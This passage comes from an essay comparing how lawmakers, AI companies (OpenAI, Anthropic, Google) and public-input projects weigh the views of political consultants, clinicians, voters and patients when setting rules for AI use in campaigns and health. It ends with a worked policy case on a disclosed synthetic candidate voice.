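A companion law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez rejected that law too, this time because Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

Under strict scrutiny, it doesn't help a state to show that 80 percent of the public wants a ban. It would help to show that deepfakes do serious harm and that answering them with more speech doesn't work. Listener tests and consultants who measure how ads affect people could supply some of that evidence. The ruling on the label also depended on a practical detail that any video editor would have spotted immediately.

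Courts have generally been more willing to uphold laws that require campaigns to identify themselves or their methods than to uphold bans. A separate California law, which the *Kohls* case didn't challenge, requires political committees to label ads that they generate or substantially alter with AI. This law can't stop a private citizen from posting a fake, but it covers the consultants and campaigns whose conduct is at issue here.

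A Minnesota law makes it a crime to share certain deepfakes near an election without the consent of the person shown, if the aim is to influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator asked a federal judge to block the law, and she refused in January 2025. She found that the law didn't cover Kohls's labeled parodies and that the legislator had waited too long to sue. Her decision didn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

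### How the European rules differ

The European Union mostly regulates how campaigns buy and deliver ads. Its regulation on political advertising, most of which took effect in October 2025, requires every paid political ad to carry a label and a notice showing who sponsored it, how much they paid, and which election it concerns. Anyone who uses personal data to target an online political ad needs the recipient's explicit consent to use it for that purpose. They also have to disclose whether they used AI to target or deliver the ad. The regulation forbids profiling people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or political opinions. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 6 percent of their annual worldwide turnover.

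These rules apply whether an ad is true, false or synthetic, so officials don't have to decide what counts as deceptive. The EU's AI Act separately requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with a lighter duty for obvious satire. An American state could copy the funding notices more easily than a ban on targeting, which would probably face its own First Amendment challenge.

The consent rule also gives affected people control that a poll cannot. Most American consultants accept emotional appeals tailored to people who appear from their data to be out of work or short of money. In Europe, each recipient of an online ad can refuse to have their data used that way, whatever the majority thinks.

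But Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU, and both blamed the new requirements. Established parties can reach voters through news coverage, while a new candidate may depend on cheap online ads. Most voters who wanted more honest advertising had not asked for less of it on the largest platforms.

### Whose views reach the people who write rules

Consultants have a more direct route to regulators than voters do. California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's law on AI labels, had to work out how the labels should look and when campaigns need them. Its chair, Adam Silver, said in Greenwood's *Q&A* (2026) that the commission had heard from good-government groups, political attorneys and campaign consultants, "which we really relied on". He thought the result would be easy for campaigns to apply and would give the public the disclosure it expects.

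That is roughly the division of labor defended earlier, in which elected legislators set the aim and practitioners help with the details. It is a sensible way to avoid another label that fills the screen. But Silver didn't mention any survey or test of what disclosure ordinary voters expect. Good-government groups may have represented them well, although such groups tend to know and care far more about campaign law than most voters.

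Silver also told Greenwood that one California consultant emails him whenever Campaigns & Elections publishes an article about AI. One of those emails concerned the AAPC's research on disclaimers. Silver concluded from it that a label affects how voters interpret a candidate's message and so affects speech. The research supports that conclusion, and a regulator should know about it. But Silver heard about it from a consultant, and the consultants' own association had paid for the research.

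Anyone could comment in the federal process, and individual citizens did. But people who comment on a proposed federal rule are unusual, and 2,000 comments can't show what most voters think. The commission turned down the petition largely because it doubted its own powers, so the number of comments didn't decide the matter.

A state agency could get better evidence from voters by testing several versions of a label on a random sample of residents before adopting one. It could invite consultants to propose the versions, because they know what fits on a screen. It could also ask participants whether they still object to the ad after reading the label, so legislators would know whether voters want a clearer notice or a different rule.

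## How AI companies weigh professionals and the public

A campaign that clones a voice has to follow both state law and the terms of the company whose model it uses. Those terms affect both consultants and voters, but the company earns money from the consultants and usually nothing from the voters who get the calls.

AI companies have a reason to listen to political consultants more than to voters. A consultant whose job stalls because a model refuses a request can complain or switch to a competitor, while a voter fooled by a cloned voice rarely knows which company's model produced it. If customers' money and complaints shape the rules, companies are likely to loosen restrictions that customers dislike and keep those that cost them little revenue.

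Companies also have reasons to resist this pressure. A fake that swung an election could lead to lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers outside politics. Many voters and patients use chatbots themselves, so companies have reason to keep their trust. Campaigns are also minor customers, because the money advertisers spend promoting AI-generated ads goes mainly to broadcasters and platforms, not to the companies whose models made the ads. Banning campaign work therefore costs a company little revenue, and doesn't show that it would side with the public against hospitals or banks.

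### What the usage policies allow campaigns to do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit political campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines this as creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may not use OpenAI's products to write or polish mass emails, produce robocalls, run a public chatbot, or decide which voter should get which message. They may use them to prepare internal memos, analyze polls and draft or polish speeches, including speeches to large audiences.

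OpenAI has enforced this kind of rule before. In January 2024 it banned the start-up Delphi from its platform after Delphi built Dean.Bot, which imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, for a super PAC supporting him, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. The super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model. Clark Dean's chatbot would also break the current rule if it ran on an OpenAI model, even if it clearly disclosed that it was AI.

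The ban is close to what voters want, but OpenAI doesn't justify it by citing their views. OpenAI says the ban is meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that the ban continues while "the public, policymakers, campaigns, and companies" develop norms. The ban is therefore provisional, and campaigns are among the groups whose views will shape whatever replaces it. OpenAI hasn't explained how it would tell when the norms are ready.

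Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its rules on political uses. Its June 2024 policy banned soliciting votes, donations or public support for a political entity. In August 2025 the company narrowed its restrictions to voter targeting and to uses that deceive people or disrupt elections. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that users had said the blanket rule got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The next version took effect on November 12, 2026, nine days after the midterms. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that it no longer contains the ban on targeting voters through their individual profiles.

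The customer-pressure theory predicts the two rounds of loosening in 14 months, especially since Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes the yearly revisions to customer feedback as well as the models' growing capabilities. But the 2024 rule was very broad, and a company could sensibly narrow it without considering revenue. The 2026 revision also added a rule against seeding search engines and AI systems with networks of sites that pose as independent sources, which some paying customers will dislike. Anthropic may also now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the previous version referred to learning of one.

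Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now concentrates on deception. It bans mass automated messages to voters that hide their artificial origin, and content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, including "synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic". Chatbots that talk to the public must disclose that they are AI. Ordinary campaign writing is acceptable, and Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) includes "creating campaign content" among the legitimate requests its models should fulfill.

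The table compares the two companies' rules with the surveys of consultants and the public.

| Use of AI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Whose judgment the rules match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fundraising emails | No | Yes, unless they mislead people or hide their artificial origin | Anthropic's matches consultants. OpenAI's is stricter than voters, who are about evenly split |
| Messages tailored to individual voters | No, even if a person reviews them | Yes, within the general rules on deception and privacy | OpenAI's matches the public, Anthropic's matches consultants |
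| Public campaign chatbot | No | Yes, if it discloses that it is AI | OpenAI's probably matches the public. No survey covers consultants |
| Undisclosed fake supporters | No | No | Both match both groups |
| Candidate's own voice in an ad, with consent and a label | No | Apparently yes | OpenAI's matches voters, Anthropic's matches about half of consultants |
| Labeled video of an opponent saying invented words | No | Probably not, unless it is clearly parody | Both match voters and the AAPC's official position |
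| Internal research and planning | Yes | Yes | Both match consultants. The public is more comfortable with this than with most other uses |

Anthropic's rule on opponents lists "fabricated statements" alongside undisclosed synthetic media, but it isn't clear whether a label would excuse a fabricated statement. A separate ban on false or misleading information about candidates suggests that it wouldn't, though a campaign could argue that a labeled video misleads nobody.

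Most consultants accept emotional appeals to people who seem to be out of work or short of money, and dropping the targeting rule matters most for these appeals. Anthropic still forbids deceptive or abusive practices that exploit someone's economic situation. That ban would cover a fake offer of debt relief, but probably not an honest message about unemployment benefits sent only to people who had lost their jobs.

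Google's revised generative AI policy of December 2024 had no separate ban on campaigning. It prohibited impersonating people without explicit disclosure, or making misleading claims about democratic processes, in order to deceive. These rules, like Anthropic's current ones, are close to what consultants say they want.

Because the companies' policies differ, a consultant whom one company turns away can go to another, as Dean Phillips's supporters planned to do. Voters then get only as much protection as the most permissive company with a good enough model provides. OpenAI supports a federal bill against knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about candidates, perhaps partly because a law would also bind its competitors. But the bill is much narrower than OpenAI's own policy. It would probably allow a labeled recording of a candidate's real words.

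Few people seem to break Anthropic's election rules, at least in its consumer app. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002 percent, or roughly five, violated the rules. But a vendor that texts thousands of voters would more likely connect its own software to the model than type into the app. The figure also depends on what the rules prohibit, so it doesn't measure how many people used the model in ways that voters would reject.

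### Patients and readers in the same policies

In medicine, the policies divide authority between professionals and patients. Anthropic requires that a qualified person review a diagnosis or treatment recommendation before a patient relies on it, and that the patient be told about the AI. OpenAI requires appropriate involvement by a licensed professional in building tools that give others tailored medical advice, and human review before a system automates high-stakes medical actions. Its usage policies have no general requirement to tell the patient about the AI, so Anthropic's rule is closer to what most American adults want.

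However, Anthropic exempts internal drafting and summarizing that isn't itself the recommendation. An AI scribe that only drafts consultation notes would probably qualify, so the policy lets physicians decide what to tell patients about scribes, the use on which the two groups seem to differ most.

Anthropic's latest revision reduced protections for readers. Rijo noted that the 2025 policy treated automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use, so a person had to review it and the publisher had to disclose the AI. The 2026 policy removed such content from the high-risk list. A news site still may not mislead people about where its content comes from, but it no longer has a specific duty to label an AI-written article. Almost all the local news consumers surveyed by Trusting News wanted to know about such use. Because publishers pay for the model and readers don't, this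 change fits the predicted bias better than the changes on campaigning do. Anthropic may also have wanted to reserve the list for decisions that can deprive someone of a job, a home or medical care.

### OpenAI's survey on model behavior

OpenAI has also asked members of the public about its Model Spec. After pilot studies with around 1,000 people, it ran another exercise of about the same size, which it described in *Collective alignment* (2025).

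The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. They didn't read the Model Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 requests that a user might make to a chatbot, on subjects where people's values differ. For each request, they ranked four answers from best to worst and explained their ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model.

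To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, the researchers gave the Spec to another model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers accordingly. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time on average. To find out where they disagreed, the researchers had GPT-5 Thinking grade each conversation's relevance to each section of the Spec from 1 to 5, then measured agreement for each section using only the conversations graded 5. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

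The 80 percent figure does not mean that 80 percent of people endorse the Model Spec. If agreement means that the person and the ranker put two answers in the same order, random guessing would score 50 percent. The ranker had also been trained on data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with participants fairly often without being given the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that this training probably influenced the rankings. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much the document contributed to the agreement.

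OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording, and tested whether that wording made the ranker agree more with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed points the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent.

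Some proposals only clarified wording that was already close to what participants wanted, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reported that the updated guidelines covered political content.

The two areas that stood out among the proposals OpenAI did not adopt appear, from its explanation, to have been tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI mentioned large-scale, targeted political persuasion as a reason for caution, and noted that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. The reviewers also asked whether the model could reliably infer a user's intentions. These concerns are reasonable, and someone ranking four answers to a single request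 has little reason to consider what would happen if thousands of campaigns made the same request.

If that reading is right, participants were more permissive about political content than OpenAI, even though most voters object to campaigns' public-facing uses of AI. The two results are compatible because participants ranking answers to a user's request imagine being the user, while voters judging a robocall imagine receiving it. OpenAI therefore learned more about what people want from a chatbot than about how they would let others use one on them.

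The participants also had the least influence over the most binding rules. The Model Spec arranges instructions in a hierarchy, and neither developers nor users can override the rules at the top. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes higher in that hierarchy. It also never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. OpenAI consulted participants but kept the decision, and it listed legitimacy among the exercise's limitations.

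### The criteria behind people's rankings

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released data on why participants preferred some answers to others (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

The dataset has two versions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For example, on a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the model should leave out religious commentary under one criterion and include Islamic context under another. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues warned that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

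The scoring of the full version gives individuals a surprising amount of weight. If an answer satisfies a criterion, it receives

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

and the researchers add up these amounts and divide by the highest achievable score. Suppose 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5. It contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 also contributes 10, although nobody else has seen it. That protects unusual views, but it also means that a few insistent people could shift the score.

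In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, putting about three quarters of the pairs in the right order. An answer can therefore suit the group and still displease many of its members.

Some participants considered people other than the user. In one request, a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the model to challenge the stereotype and warn him about the legal risks, and they rejected helping him within the limits of the law. The women he would turn away were obvious victims, but the recipients of a fundraising email are much easier to forget when someone asks for help writing it.

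The same method could compare practitioners with affected publics. Researchers could have consultants and voters write criteria for the same campaign requests, once as the person making the request and once as the person receiving the message. They would need to keep the groups separate and use the full version, because the core version would remove much of the disagreement they wanted to study.

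### Anthropic's public constitution

An earlier project went further by training a model on rules that the public had written. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran it in 2023, and Huang and colleagues published the results in 2024. They recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative of the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because such people had given poor-quality answers in a pilot. The people excluded can still get scam calls that use cloned voices, and they may be the easiest to fool.

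Participants voted on statements about how an AI chatbot should behave. They could propose their own statements after casting at least 30 votes or voting on everything available. In total, they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, offensive statements and requests they considered impossible to implement through a constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

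The online platform Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest qualifying score was about 0.72, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed support from about 85 percent of each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72).

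Because the threshold was so high, the public's constitution contains little that people seriously dispute. If the two groups had been consultants and voters, neither a rule allowing disclosed fakes of candidates' voices nor a rule banning them would have qualified. The method would have identified the groups' shared opposition to undisclosed fakes, but Anthropic would still have had to decide whether to allow disclosed ones.

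Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model might refuse. These results show that a company can use public input without making its model less capable, but the researchers had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution, so it is unclear whether it did what the public wanted.

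The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company added a principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. When Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026, it described feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but no similar public vote. Anthropic still works with the Collective Intelligence Project, which it named in April 2026 as one of three outside organizations helping to review how its models handle freedom of expression, including political conversations. Such organizations can raise the public's concerns, but they are neither elected nor randomly selected from the population.

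### What clinicians decide

Professionals have had a more direct influence on answers about health. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test that grades answers in 5,000 health conversations using criteria written by 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. They wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of the models' answers and advised on the general approach.

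As part of this work, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to people in serious mental health situations. OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether an answer was desirable. The agreement expected by chance depends on the share of answers rated desirable. If clinicians rated half of all answers desirable, two who rated at random would agree 50 percent of the time. If they rated 80 percent desirable, chance agreement would be 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), not far below the reported figure. Either way, a different clinician could reach a different verdict on many of the answers.

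HealthBench and CoVal both consist of criteria that people wrote for judging a model's answers, but OpenAI presented them differently. It offered HealthBench, whose criteria were written by physicians, as a measure of how good a model is at health conversations. It warned that CoVal's criteria represented the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and that a higher score is not always better.

Much of this difference is justified, because physicians are far more likely than patients to notice when an answer about a drug interaction is wrong. But a good answer to someone who is suicidal also has to keep that person talking, and people who have been suicidal know which replies made them feel dismissed. Patients also have a claim to decide how bluntly they hear bad news. OpenAI's accounts of the two projects describe no panel of patients with a comparable role. OpenAI could give patients such a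 role without letting them overrule physicians on dosages. Clinicians could grade whether an answer is medically sound, and patients could grade whether they understood it and could use it.

### A policy for one disclosed voice

Suppose a candidate for governor agrees to let her campaign clone her voice for a television ad. The voice would read something she once told a newspaper, with a notice that the voice is synthetic. The company whose model would produce the voice must decide whether to allow this.

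If the company deferred to practitioners, its policy might allow users to synthesize a candidate's voice in an ad if the candidate consents and the ad discloses it. Consultants are too divided to have a settled view, but more of them call the disclosed voice ethical than unethical. If the company followed the AAPC's framework instead of the members' survey, it might not require disclosure if the candidate had approved the script.

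If an AI company deferred to voters, its policy might ban synthesizing a candidate's voice in campaign ads, even with consent and disclosure. Four in five likely voters call a similar use unacceptable. The company would still have to ask them about exceptions, because a general question about synthetic voices doesn't show whether they would object to one used by a man who lost his voice to cancer.

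Divided authority would take more work. The company could ask a random sample of voters what share of the audience a campaign may leave believing that the voice is real. If they settled on 10 percent, at least 90 percent of viewers would have to understand that the voice was synthetic. Consultants would then propose notices that fit into a 30-second ad, and researchers who don't sell ads would test them. A line of small text that only 82 percent of viewers understood would fail, while a spoken notice that 93 percent of 400 viewers understood would pass, even with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

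After seeing the results, the voters would have one more decision to make. Some may object to a synthetic voice even if it fools nobody, and consultants have no expertise that could prove them wrong. If most of the sample still wanted such voices kept out of ads that people can't avoid, the policy would ban them there but could allow them in a chatbot that people choose to open. The policy might then read: "You may synthesize a consenting candidate's voice for people who choose to hear it, with a notice that has passed our test."

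The table shows how the three policies apply to four versions of the case, assuming the sampled voters accept synthetic voices once the notice works.

| Use of the voice | Practitioners decide | Voters decide | Divided authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television ad with a notice that 93% understand | Allow | Ban | Allow |
| Television ad with a notice that 82% understand | Allow | Ban | Ban until the notice improves |
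| Chatbot that a voter chooses to open | Allow with a notice | Ask voters, since the polls don't cover it | Allow with a notice that passes the test |
| Voice restored after an illness | Allow with a notice | Ban unless voters approve an exception | Allow with a notice that passes the test |

OpenAI's current policy matches the voters' judgment on the television ads, and Anthropic's appears to match the practitioners', though neither company set its policy by asking the two groups about this case. Divided authority would take more work than either policy, but a company could test each common type of ad once and reuse the results. It could also build the spoken notice into the audio file so that campaigns don't have to add it, although a video editor could remove it in seconds.
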